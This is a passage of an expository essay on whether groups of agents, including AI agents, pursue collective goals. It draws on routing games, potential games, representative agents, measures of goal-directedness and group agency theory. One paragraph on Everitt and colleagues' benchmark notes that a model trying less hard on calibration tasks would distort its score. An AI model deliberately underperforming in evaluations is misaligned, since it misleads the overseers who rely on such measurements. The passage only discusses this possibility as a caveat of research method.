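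Nagel's version of independence is also hard to apply to Lenia. The rule that updates the grid determines how the creature turns, given the blind region. If we treat that rule as a law of nature, the turn and the region are not independent, just as the marble's position and the force on it are not. If we treat it as part of how the creature is built, they are as independent as the engine and its governor. The same problem arises with any software, since people wrote all of its rules.

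The energy restriction does little to help tell whether a group of AI agents pursues a goal. The agents' computers draw power whether or not the agents pursue anything, and the possible goals are usually things like the length of a queue, which takes no extra energy to keep at 100 rather than 300.

### Members that regulate together

Members of a group can each regulate the same variable, or they can compensate for one another. The ten agents in the earlier example have 100 jobs in their queue and receive 50 new jobs an hour. Suppose that each agent clears 5 jobs an hour, plus one more for every 20 jobs in the queue above 100. If one agent crashes, the other nine at first clear only 45 jobs an hour, so the queue grows. It levels off at about 111 jobs, when each agent clears about 5.6 an hour. If the agents instead divide the work by sending messages, the nine can take over the crashed agent's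 five jobs an hour at once, and the queue need not grow.

The queue's length is still weak evidence. Agents that ignored one another but kept speeding up for as long as the queue was above 100 would also bring it back to 100. A better test is to take one agent offline and hold the queue at 100 by adding or removing jobs. Agents that respond only to the queue will each keep doing 5 jobs an hour. If the remaining agents speed up, they are responding to the loss of the agent.

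Battle built a small robot that shows joint regulation without messages. Each of its two motors had its own homeostat unit, and the units were not connected. Both units received the light level from a lamp, and the robot rewired itself at random if the light became too dim. In one stable solution it circled the lamp in reverse about every 6.7 seconds, with the left motor running faster than the right. Each unit affected the other only by moving the robot, much as two agents may affect each other only through a shared file. Battle also found many stable solutions in which the robot spun on the spot. These also kept the light constant, so an observer who expected the robot to seek the lamp would have mistaken its goal.

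Whether one unit's setting is right depends on what the other does. Ashby made the same point about chewing, where no movement of the tongue is wrong in itself, but some are wrong when the teeth are closing. Directive correlation can express this if we treat one member's response as part of another's circumstances. In the earlier example, ten agents each started all ten of the servers their website was missing. Any one of these responses would have been right alone, but together they overshot the target of 100 servers, so the group's response was not directively correlated with reaching it.

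Suppose a shared message names the agent that should act. If it names agent 3, agent 3 starts ten servers and the others start none. The message serves as c, and the agents' responses are matched to one another. If agent 3 received a message naming agent 3 while agent 4 received one naming agent 4, both would act and the site would have 110 servers. The agents can therefore be directively correlated with one another as well as with the state of the website.

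Sommerhoff's condition still counts some systems that few people would call goal-directed, such as the queue that stays near 100 because customers go elsewhere when it is long. A busy spell lengthens the queue and also reduces the number of people who join it. If as many people joined a long queue as a short one, it would not come back to 100, and nothing physically prevents them from joining. The customers therefore meet the condition, although each only wants to avoid a long wait. Requiring independence may exclude the marble, but it doesn't exclude the settled states that people or AI agents reach when each does what suits it best.

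## Equilibria that look like collective goals

A steady state, such as the queue that impatient customers keep near 100 jobs, is an equilibrium if no member gains by changing its own behavior alone. An equilibrium can look much like a collective goal because members who depart from it often have their own reasons to return. When pricing algorithms settle on high prices without any agreement, it is similarly hard to tell whether they are pursuing a collective goal.

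### Order that nobody intends

Literature of Liberty's *Invisible Hand Explanations of Society* (1982) quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that when we see an orderly arrangement, we "instinctively assume" someone put it there on purpose. An invisible-hand explanation shows how the order could have arisen without a plan. The name comes from Adam Smith's phrase, which economists often use for the way people pursuing their own interests can produce a result that suits society as a whole.

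The philosopher Robert Nozick used an invisible-hand explanation to explain how a state could arise without anyone intending to create one. People agree to protect one another, firms start to sell protection, and one firm comes to dominate the rest, becoming at least a very minimal state. *Invisible-Hand Explanations* (Nozick, 1994) distinguishes two processes that can produce such patterns. In an equilibrium process, each part adjusts to its local conditions, which changes the conditions for its neighbors, and the adjustments add up to a pattern. In a filtering process, something removes whatever doesn't fit. If an operator shuts down every AI agent that exceeds its budget, the remaining agents will all be within budget, even if none of them is trying to save money.

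Such patterns need not be good for anyone, and Nozick says that his term is descriptive, not normative. In *The Invisible Hand and the Cunning of Reason*, Ullmann-Margalit (1997) distinguishes aggregative explanations, in which individual actions add up to a pattern, from evolutionary ones, in which a pattern survives selection. She argues that conservatives who cite the invisible hand against social planners have confused the two. An explanation of how a pattern arose does not show that the pattern serves a purpose.

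### Two roads

An example that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou shows how far an equilibrium can be from anything the members would want. Many drivers choose between two roads. The first takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it, and the second always takes one hour. The first road is never slower, and it is faster unless everyone uses it, so all the drivers take it and each spends an hour.

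The drivers could do better. If half of them took the second road, those on the first would need only half an hour, and the total would be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 hours. In general the total time is x² + 1 − x, which is lowest at x = 0.5. The equilibrium minimizes something else, as Roughgarden (2007), in *Routing Games*, shows:

x²/2 + 1 − x

No driver cares about this function, but it falls whenever drivers switch to the faster road, because its slope, x − 1, is the difference between the two travel times. The x²/2 term is the total travel time the drivers on the first road would have if they joined it one after another and each met only the traffic already there. It leaves out the delay each driver causes for those who joined earlier, which a selfish driver also ignores.

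| Share on the first road (x) | Hours on the first road | Total time, x² + 1 − x | x²/2 + 1 − x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Suppose the police force a fifth of the drivers onto the second road. Total time falls to 0.84. When the police leave, those drivers notice that the first road takes only 0.8 hours and go back to it, and total time returns to 1. Nobody gains, because the drivers who switched back still spend an hour and the other four fifths now spend an hour instead of 0.8.

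The drivers do very well by the behavioral criteria. They end up on the first road from any starting split and return to it after the disturbance, much as a marble rolls back to the bottom of its bowl. Every switch moves them toward that outcome, so they would get a perfect score on Lee and McShea's measure of persistence. They would also adapt if the second road took 0.6 hours, leaving the first until it also took 0.6. Their return to the first road after the disturbance makes low travel time an implausible group goal, but it doesn't rule out every other goal.

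### Potential games

The two roads belong to a general class, potential games, which the game theorists Monderer and Shapley studied. Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, define a potential game as one with a single function φ of everybody's choices that tracks each member's payoff u. Whenever one member changes its choice while the others keep theirs,

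φ(new choice, others) − φ(old choice, others) = u(new choice, others) − u(old choice, others).

For the roads, φ is the function above with a minus sign, because drivers want less travel time.

Suppose the members of a group in a finite potential game change their choices one at a time, and only when they gain by it. Each change raises φ, and there are only finitely many combinations of choices, so the changes must eventually stop. They can stop only where no member can gain by changing its choice alone, which is an equilibrium. The group will therefore settle from any starting point, and will settle again after a disturbance, as long as its members keep making improvements of this kind.

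The same routing game can settle into different equilibria. Roughgarden gives an example with four players, each of whom can take a direct route or a two-step one. It is an equilibrium for all four to go direct, at a total cost of 4, and also for all four to take two steps, at a total cost of 10. In the version with a great many drivers, each a negligible share of the traffic, every equilibrium has the same total cost.

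Candogan and colleagues point out that the interactions φ captures are equivalent to a game of common interest, in which all the members receive the same payoff. Selfish drivers therefore have the same reasons to switch as a team that wants φ to be high, so someone who watches the drivers switch one by one can't tell which they are.

Other games have no such function. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Whatever they show, one of them gains by switching. These switches form a cycle, so φ would have to rise at every step and still return to its starting value, which is impossible.

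### Consistent members, inconsistent groups

Economists often describe a whole economy as one imaginary consumer, the representative agent, whose choices match everyone's combined choices. A group's goal can't always be found this way, because the group's choices can be inconsistent even when each member's are consistent.

In an invented example, two AI agents each have $12 to spend on processor time and storage. Agent A always buys 6 hours of processor time first and spends the rest on storage. Agent B always buys 6 units of storage first and spends the rest on processor time.

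| Prices | Agent A buys | Agent B buys | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor $2, storage $1 | 6 processor | 3 processor, 6 storage | 9 processor, 6 storage |
| Processor $1, storage $2 | 6 processor, 3 storage | 6 storage | 6 processor, 9 storage |

Each agent consistently pursues a simple aim, but together they buy more processor time when processor time is expensive and more storage when storage is expensive. At each set of prices, the combination they bought at the other prices would have cost $21 and left them $3. A single shopper who did this would violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, which forbids choosing one basket when a second is affordable and then choosing the second when the first is affordable.

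In the 1970s, Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu showed how little structure a group must inherit from its members. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, explains the result for an economy in which people trade goods they already own. Each person's excess demand is what they want at given prices minus what they have. If everyone has ordinary textbook preferences, the economy's total excess demand changes without jumps as prices change, has a total value of zero, and depends only on relative prices. Debreu proved that for any function with these three properties, one can find textbook consumers whose total excess demand matches it at all prices above some small minimum.

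This result shows what can happen, but some markets may still behave like one sensible buyer. Kirman lists assumptions that guarantee this, for example that everyone has identical preferences and divides their spending among goods in the same proportions whatever their income. He thinks few economists would find these assumptions plausible for people. A hundred copies of one AI model with the same instructions might come closer to meeting them.

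Even a representative agent that makes exactly the group's choices can misrepresent what the members want. Kirman cites a numerical example by the economist Michael Jerison in which the representative prefers one of two situations and both individuals it stands for prefer the other. The two-road example shows a weaker form of this problem. An imaginary planner who minimizes x²/2 + 1 − x prefers x = 1 to x = 0.8, though no driver is better off at x = 1 and most are worse off.

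Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, show that a group has preferences of the same type as its members only under very restrictive conditions. For example, two agents might share every reward and each have constant relative risk aversion, which measures how reluctant an agent is to gamble a given fraction of a reward. If one agent's risk aversion is 0.2, the other's is 0.8, and the group weighs their utilities equally, then by Jackson and Yariv's formula the group's risk aversion is 0.5 for a reward of 1 but about 0.24 for a reward of 100. This is less damaging to the idea of a group goal than the buying agents are, because the pair still has consistent preferences over shared rewards, though without the constant risk aversion that each agent has.

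### "It is only an equilibrium"

A skeptic might say that the drivers have no collective goal because everyone taking the first road is only an equilibrium. On this view, each member responds only to its own incentives, these responses fully explain the outcome, and a group does not pursue an outcome that its members' separate responses fully explain.

Finding that a group is at an equilibrium doesn't show that its members are selfish. A coding team whose members all care only about working software may also be at an equilibrium, if no member could improve the software by changing only their own behavior.

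The members' responses to their incentives may be only part of the explanation, because someone may have chosen those incentives. Roughgarden describes a toll equal to the extra delay that one more driver causes for the others. With half the traffic on the first road, that toll would be worth half an hour. The first road would then cost a driver x + 0.5, the second would still cost 1, and the drivers would settle at an even split, the best one available. They would return to that split after a disturbance, but the goal would belong to whoever set the toll. Nozick considers institutions of this sort, whose designers arrange incentives to produce a pattern, and notes that the designers can see the pattern but the people inside cannot.

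Explaining a group's behavior in terms of its members also does not rule out a goal for the whole. Nozick suggests that a theory of a person as many small interacting parts, none of them an agent, might count as an invisible-hand explanation. If such explanations excluded goals, this theory would imply that people have none. In AI, the two parts of an actor-critic system each respond only to their own incentives, yet the pair plausibly pursues reward.

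If the members' incentives already explain why an outcome returns after a disturbance, its return is no further evidence that the group pursues a goal.

A behaviorist can reply that the drivers do count as an agent if treating them as one predicts what they do. Jørgensen and colleagues take this approach to collective agency and mention a market of buyers and sellers as a possible case, even though its members want different things. On this view, it doesn't matter that no driver cares about x²/2 + 1 − x, because a planner who minimized it would do just what the drivers do when the police leave and when the second road gets faster.

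The reply does exclude some groups. The two buying agents would fail the behaviorist's standard, because no consistent buyer with the same preferences at both sets of prices would make their purchases. But whether a group meets the standard depends on which changes we have tried. Kirman warns that a representative agent that fits an economy before a policy change may no longer fit afterward. To find out whether a group pursues a goal, we need a change for which the group goal and the members' separate incentives lead to different predictions.

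### Changing what the goal requires

A test for a collective goal should change what that goal requires without changing each member's own incentives. For example, a thousand AI agents might each send requests through one of two identical servers. An agent's wait in seconds equals the share of the agents on its server. The agents split evenly, so each waits half a second, and they return to an even split after an outage pushes them onto one server. An even split also gives the lowest average wait. The even split could therefore come from each agent seeking a short wait for itself or from the group pursuing a low average.

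The experimenter now adds a delay to every request on either server, equal in seconds to the share of the other agents that are on A. If a share x is on A, an agent there waits about x + x seconds, and an agent on B waits about (1 − x) + x. The added delay is the same on both servers, so an agent that wants a short wait has the same reasons to switch as before. Self-interested agents will stay at an even split, with an average wait of 1 second. But the average is now x² + (1 − x)² + x, which is lowest at x = 0.25, where it is 0.875 seconds. A group that aimed for a low average would move half of the agents on A to B, and would have to keep them there even though any agent on B could then cut its own wait from 1 second to 0.5 by switching.

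Candogan and colleagues use "nonstrategic" for the part of a member's payoff that depends only on what the others do. Changing this part does not change any equilibrium, but it can change which outcomes are best for the members. This is why the experimenter must count only the *other* agents on A. If an agent's own choice affected its delay, the test would give it a new reason to switch. This would matter if there were ten agents instead of a thousand.

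The agents also need to know about the new delay, or the group can't adjust to it. But telling them may change their behavior. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior in Dynamic Routing Games*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had language-model agents repeatedly choose routes through a network, and tested eight ways of describing the earlier rounds to them. The agents came closer to equilibrium and switched routes less often when they saw a summary rather than a full transcript, their own past choices rather than everyone's, and how much better they could have done rather than what they earned.

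The experiment used the network of Braess's paradox, which has two routes. The travel time on each is 1 plus the share of drivers using it, so an even split gives everyone a travel time of 1.5. If a link that takes no time to cross is added between the routes, everyone uses it in equilibrium, and everyone's travel time rises to 2. Agents that stayed off the link would seem to be cooperating, but they might only be struggling with a long transcript.

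To help with this problem in the server test, the experimenter could add a control group of agents with a fixed extra delay of half a second, described in the same format. At an even split, both groups would see the same waits, but the fixed delay wouldn't change which split is best. If both groups moved toward B, the cause would probably be the new information rather than the average wait.

A shift toward B in the first group alone would be good evidence that something other than self-interest is causing it. It would not show that the group has a goal of its own, because each agent might separately care about the average. Jørgensen and colleagues show that even two agents with a shared payoff don't always act as a single agent would. In their example, each agent receives 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. If both have settled on 0, neither gains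 by switching alone, so they may stay there, whereas a single agent controlling both choices would pick 1 for both.

A further test starts with two agents that each get a payoff of 2 if both choose 0 and 1 if both choose 1. Once they settle on 0, the tester swaps the payoffs. Agents that respond only to each other's current choice will stay at 0, even though they want the same thing. If they move to 1 together, separate responses can't explain the change. They might have exchanged messages, or each might have chosen 1 because it expected the other to follow.

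If the thousand agents stay evenly split, they are probably not aiming for a low average wait. They could still have a different goal, such as keeping the two servers equally busy, which would require an even split despite the added delay. To test for that goal, the experimenter could send outside traffic to A that raises its load without slowing the agents' requests. Agents that care only about their own waits would have no reason to move, but a group that wanted equal loads would shift some of its work to B.

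## Attributing a goal because it predicts behavior

If we count the drivers on the two roads as one agent because this predicts what they do, we are taking what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. This means treating a thing as rational, working out what it should do given the beliefs and desires it would probably have, and predicting that it will do that. We could also predict a thing's behavior from physics (the physical stance) or from what its makers built it to do (the design stance). On Dennett's view, something has goals if the intentional stance predicts its behavior better than simpler descriptions do.

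*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it takes a parabolic path, and Newton's laws predict the path without assuming that the stone wants anything. A thermostat is a borderline case because the mechanical rule "heat when it's cold" and the goal "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. A mechanical description of a program that plays Go well would be mostly a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and very informative.

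Dennett thought that goals attributed this way were more than fictions. He held that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than an item-by-item list, whether or not anyone has noticed it. A thousand digits that alternate between 0 and 1 contain a real pattern, while a thousand coin tosses almost certainly don't. If "they keep the queue near 100" summarizes months of ten agents' behavior, that behavior contains a real pattern too, even though the agents have no common brain.

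### Any behavior maximizes something

The obvious objection is that we can always invent a goal that fits. Suppose that three agents delete a file, restore it, and delete it again. Two lines turn this into perfectly rational behavior:

- U = 1 if the agents delete the file, restore it, and delete it again.
- U = 0 if they do anything else.

After watching a group of agents, we can define a function U so that nothing else they could have done would have scored higher, and then say that they maximized U. We could do the same for a falling stone. A U defined this way doesn't help us predict what the agents will do next.

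One reply is to restrict the goals we allow. If a goal has to concern the state of the file rather than the agents' actions, the three agents did badly, because at least one of their steps was a mistake whether the goal was to delete the file or keep it. Another reply is to penalize complex goals. This counts against U, which has to specify the whole behavior and so is no shorter than a list of what happened. We could also require a goal to predict behavior better than a rival model, such as a simple reflex or chance. The measures below combine these replies in different ways.

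Jørgensen and colleagues add the condition that a non-trivial agent must behave differently in at least two situations. This excludes a script that always does the same thing, but it still allows a system that reacts haphazardly, because every reaction is optimal if utility is constant.

### Agents, devices and chance

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation, which runs as follows:

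1. Describe the system as a device, meaning a rule that maps its situation directly to an action.
2. Describe it as an agent, meaning a goal together with a planner that usually picks the best action for that goal and sometimes errs.
3. Work out how probable the observed actions are under each kind of description, averaging over all the rules (call the result M_d) and all the goals (M_g). Simpler rules and goals can carry more weight in the average.
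4. Start from even odds and apply Bayes' rule, so that the probability that the system is an agent is M_g / (M_g + M_d).

The experiment used a triangle that moved around a grid containing four colored balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and to whatever was in front of it, which still allows about 10¹⁴ different rules. An agent could have one of only four goals, each to reach a particular balloon.

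| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy trip is much stronger evidence than the direct one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and few reflexes would have led there. The classification can also depend heavily on the list of candidates. A triangle that headed for one balloon and then turned toward another was classified as a device when each agent had to keep a single goal, but as an agent when agents could change goals.

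MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use pure chance as the rival instead. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is the amount by which a goal improves on guessing as a predictor of the system's decisions. For a single decision it is

MEG = max over β of E[ log p_β(d | s) − log(1/n) ]

where s is what the system observes, d is what it does, n is the number of options, and E is the average over what the system really does. The prediction p_β(d | s) is proportional to exp(β × the utility expected from d). At β = 0 it is a pure guess, and as β grows it puts nearly all the probability on the best option. This is the most random behavior that reaches a given average utility, so it assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. Choosing the β that predicts best allows for agents that pursue a goal incompetently.

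In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 80%, so its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A 50/50 guess gives log ½ = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. For several decisions, the formula adds a term for each, with the same β throughout.

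The measure is trivial if the goal concerns only the system's own actions. Any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would not be very insightful. A system scores zero for a goal if it cannot affect the outcome the goal concerns.

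They also computed scores for optimal policies on a small grid with a cliff and a target area. When they lengthened the target area from one square to four, the score for reaching it fell from 37.8 to 18.9, although the policy was still optimal. An easier goal can be achieved in more ways, so achieving it is weaker evidence that the policy pursues it. When they searched for the best-fitting goal instead, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy always went to the nearest target squares, which fits a goal of reaching those squares in particular. The measure may therefore attribute a narrower goal to a system than the one it has.

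In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) compare ways of generating a policy, such as picking one at random or picking a random reward and finding a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The reward can also be sparse, with only a few states earning anything, which should favor policies that look further ahead. They measure a policy's goal-directedness as the probability that a more goal-like method produces it, divided by the probability that a less goal-like method does. If a classifier is trained on equally many policies from each method and gives probability p that a policy came from the more goal-like one, the ratio is p / (1 − p).

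Xu and Rivera first trained classifiers on 10,000 small decision problems with ten states and four actions. The best clue was whether a policy ever stayed in the same state, which optimal policies did less often. They then fine-tuned copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on math problems. Some copies learned from only one token (a word or piece of a word) per answer, others from every token. A classifier could tell the two kinds apart from their internal activity, even among copies trained on a different set of math problems. This shows that the kind of training has a detectable effect on the model, but it is far from obvious that a model that learns from one token per answer has more of a goal.

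Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, make the intentional stance exact without relying on prediction. They check whether a system's internal dynamics are consistent with those of a rational agent that updates its beliefs and acts on them. Beliefs complicate all of these measures. For example, a mouse that goes left may want cheese and believe it is on the left, or may dislike cheese and believe it is on the right. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, therefore attribute to a system a single state with both belief-like and desire-like features.

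### Effort and internal states

A system that tries hard and lacks skill will score poorly on a measure that rewards success. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure how much of its capability a model uses:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of capability − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. Random choices give a 15 cm tower on average, and the model is capable of building a 17 cm one. If it builds a 16 cm tower, it scores 0.5. A weaker model that could manage only 16 cm would score 1 for the same tower.

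The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the models could measure them any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. The researchers assessed each model's capability by having it estimate one block's height, then simulating the towers it would have built with errors as large as those in its estimates. In other tasks, the models had to split the blocks into two towers of similar height, and in one of these the software replaced some of the model's actions with random ones. In March and April 2025, the researchers tested eight models, some about a year old, with 30 runs per setting.

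Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step of a larger task. None was fully goal-directed on the tall-tower task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that the gap may be noise. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across the four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects the model as well as the task. The method assumes that models try their hardest on the small tasks. If a model tried less hard on those, the method would underestimate its capability, and its score on the larger task would be too high.

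A capable agent may also fail because it is mistaken about its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B text maps of mazes, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and had it walk to a goal one step at a time. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference, but including a key with no door to open did. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key.

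The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity. One probe reconstructed the model's picture of the maze with about 70% accuracy. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one, so many of the failures may reflect false beliefs about the maze. Some of these matches must be due to chance, since there are only four possible moves. It is also unclear whether the model uses the picture the probe found, because altering the internal activity changed its moves only when the researchers altered every layer at once.

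*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that an internal state guides behavior. The researchers gave a coding model lists of small tasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. The output of 122 attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, indicated the next task before the model began to write it. When the researchers copied this output into a run in another programming language, the model carried out the copied task there, using different code, up to 96% of the time, as scored by another model that gave credit for partial matches. The state also lasted while the model worked on the task, but the researchers note that models of this size don't reliably get past obstacles, so the state may lack the persistence of a goal.

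### Whether the observer supplies the goal

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and an observer has to choose which of these goals to score. This is Scheffler's problem of multiple goals again, but here the choice changes the measured score. The observer also has to choose a formal model. The usual diagrams contain one agent and represent everything else as chance. With two mice, each trying to guess what the other will do, the calculation soon becomes intractable unless the observer assumes, for instance, that the mice are cooperating or competing.

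They doubt that looking inside a system helps. Different networks can pursue the same goal in very different ways, and part of a goal may lie outside the system, as when a mouse that seeks cheese is aware only of seeking something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, and a classifier given the networks' weights identified each network's task no better than chance. They conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a system fits the observer's model rather than a property of the system.

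Much of this is right, and Orseau and colleagues call their result a subjective probability. But a score can depend on the observer's choices without being arbitrary. Two observers who agree on the variables, the candidate goals and the rival model will get the same score, and if they pick a bad goal, their predictions will fail. Dennett's real patterns are similar, because our choice of where to look for them doesn't determine what is there. For example, anyone who refuses to see a strong Go program as trying to win will lose money betting against it.

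The experiment with 1,000 networks is also weak evidence that goals leave no trace inside a system, because it tested the networks' fixed weights. Sen Sharma and colleagues found task encodings in a model's activity as it ran, and could change what the model did by moving them. But they chose the tasks themselves, so they showed which of their candidates the model was pursuing without ruling out other descriptions. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as heuristics if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings.

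### Scoring a joint policy

A joint policy is the rule that maps everything a group's members observe to everything they do. In principle, each of these measures applies to a joint policy as well as to a single agent's policy, but most of them need a different rival explanation for comparison.

Orseau and colleagues' comparison would probably count the drivers on the two roads as a single agent, since a planner who minimizes x²/2 + 1 − x explains their choices better than most reflexes do. For a group, we also need to consider the explanation that the members are separate agents, each with its own goal. This explanation predicts the drivers' choices equally well. We can adapt Xu and Rivera's ratio in the same way. We could generate some joint policies by optimizing one random reward for the whole group and others by giving each member its own random reward, then ask which method is more likely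 to have produced the policy we observe.

To use Everitt and colleagues' measure, we would estimate what a team could achieve from how well each member does alone. This leaves out the work of coordinating, so a low score might mean that the members got in one another's way, not that they weren't trying. A high score might come from one strong member. If that member can do the whole task, the estimate for the team is about the same as for that member alone, and the team can score near 1 while everyone else does nothing.

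The same thing can happen with maximum entropy goal-directedness. In an invented example, traffic to a website rises or falls every hour, and each of three agents chooses whether to add or remove a server. In team A, the software ignores agents 2 and 3, which choose at random. In team B, each agent controls part of the site, and the goal is for as many agents as possible to choose correctly.

| Team | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Joint score |
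|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: agent 1 is always right | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| B: each agent is right 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.58 |

Neither team's score is good evidence of a group goal. Team A scores higher, but only one of its members affects the outcome. Team B's score is the sum of what three independent agents would score.

A joint score is more interesting when it exceeds the sum of the agents' individual scores. Suppose a site needs exactly one new server, and two agents exchange messages so that one of them starts it, each doing so half the time. An observer who cannot see the messages and scores each agent alone will give both of them 0, because each agent's choices look random. Together, the agents have four possible moves (both start a server, neither does, only agent 1 does, or only agent 2 does), and they always make one of the two that work. Their joint score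 is log ½ − log ¼ ≈ 0.69.

Even this score can come from a single member. Agent 1 may choose at random and announce its choice, while agent 2 reads the announcement and does the opposite. Only agent 2 is adjusting, and it scores 0.69 alone if we include the message in what it observes. To find out which members are responsible for a joint score, we have to score each member's decisions given what that member had observed.

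## Group agents: when a group has beliefs and aims of its own

A goal with a high joint score predicts what a group does, but it may not correspond to anything in the group. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit begin instead with what any agent must have, then ask whether a group can have it. A group agent is a group that itself has representations, aims and the capacity to act on them. Their examples include companies, courts, churches and states.

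### Three conditions and a beach

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, sets out three conditions. An agent has

- representational states, which encode how it takes things to be;
- motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be;
- a capacity to act on its surroundings in pursuit of the second in line with the first.

Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen and wants tea goes to the kitchen. The conditions for having beliefs and aims don't include having a brain or being conscious. In a group of AI agents, a line in a shared file could work as a belief if the agents update it when things change and act on it.

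For List, successfully applying Dennett's intentional stance to a system is evidence that the system is an agent, but doesn't make it one. We can predict the choices of the drivers on the two roads by imagining a planner who minimizes a certain quantity, but no state of the group encodes that quantity, so on List's view the drivers are not an agent.

Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, requires an agent to have purposive flexibility, which means pursuing a goal across significantly different situations by adjusting to the particulars of each. A sunflower reliably turns with the sun, but it adjusts to little besides the sun's angle, so Pettit doesn't count it as an agent. He does count a simple robot that sets fallen bottles and cups upright on a table, because it has to register each object's size, shape, distance and direction and move accordingly. Bad lighting may mislead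 the robot, and it may knock a bottle to the floor, but it only has to be reliable in normal circumstances. Pettit leaves it to intuition how different the situations must be, so there will be borderline cases.

Some groups cooperate impressively without meeting this condition. Suppose strangers on a beach see a child in danger in the water. Each wants to save the child but cannot do it alone, so they form a human chain. Pettit asks what the group would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the same people had been hiking and the child had been on a crumbling cliff. We could work out what such helpful people would probably do, but nothing about the group itself determines the answer. A company or club, by contrast, has what Pettit calls a plan for making plans, a standing way to decide what to do next that stays in place even when the members change.

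Like the people on the beach, AI agents can act together without forming a group agent. Several coding agents might notice an outage, divide up the repairs in a few messages and fix it, yet have nothing in place that determines how they would handle a security hole the next day.

### Three reviewers and a conjunction

A group agent needs a way to form beliefs, and a majority vote is the obvious one. Suppose three AI reviewers must decide whether to merge a change into a program. They should merge it only if the code is correct (p) and the change is needed (q).

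| | Correct (p)? | Needed (q)? | Merge (p and q)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | yes | yes | yes |
| Reviewer B | yes | no | no |
| Reviewer C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every reviewer is consistent, but a majority accepts that the change is correct, a majority accepts that it is needed, and a majority refuses to merge it. A release script that used the first two verdicts would go ahead, while one that used the third would stop. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma: a group can't be sure of both following its members' views on every question and being consistent. Counting the votes differently doesn't solve the problem. Pettit reports that roughly any procedure that settles each question from the members' views on that question alone has much the same trouble.

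A premise-based rule restores consistency by having the reviewers vote only on p and q and deriving the rest from those votes. Both pass, so the group merges the change even though two of its three members think it shouldn't. If the change must also be secure, and each reviewer rejects a different one of the three requirements, then each requirement passes by two votes to one. The group would then merge a change that every reviewer thinks it should reject.

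Other rules have different drawbacks. Moen's *Redundant Group Agency* describes a conclusion-based rule, under which the group votes on merging first and refuses. It must then drop p or q, and the rule doesn't determine which. If the reviewers instead answer the questions in sequence, with earlier answers constraining later ones, the result depends on the order. If they vote on p and then on merging, they accept p and refuse to merge, which commits them to rejecting q. If they vote on q and then on merging, they end up rejecting p. Whoever orders the questions can therefore change what the group believes without changing any reviewer's mind.

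Pettit's own illustration is a straw-vote procedure:

1. Vote on each question as it arises.
2. Check the result against the earlier votes, and adopt it provisionally if it fits.
3. If it doesn't fit, find the smallest set of votes that conflict.
4. Discuss them and give up at least one.

Here the votes on p and q stand until the vote on merging conflicts with them. The reviewers may then decide that the change is not needed, that the code is wrong, or that they should merge after all. If nobody gives way, they have failed to form an agent. Since the members' votes don't determine how they resolve the conflict, Pettit concludes that the group has to form a mind of its own.

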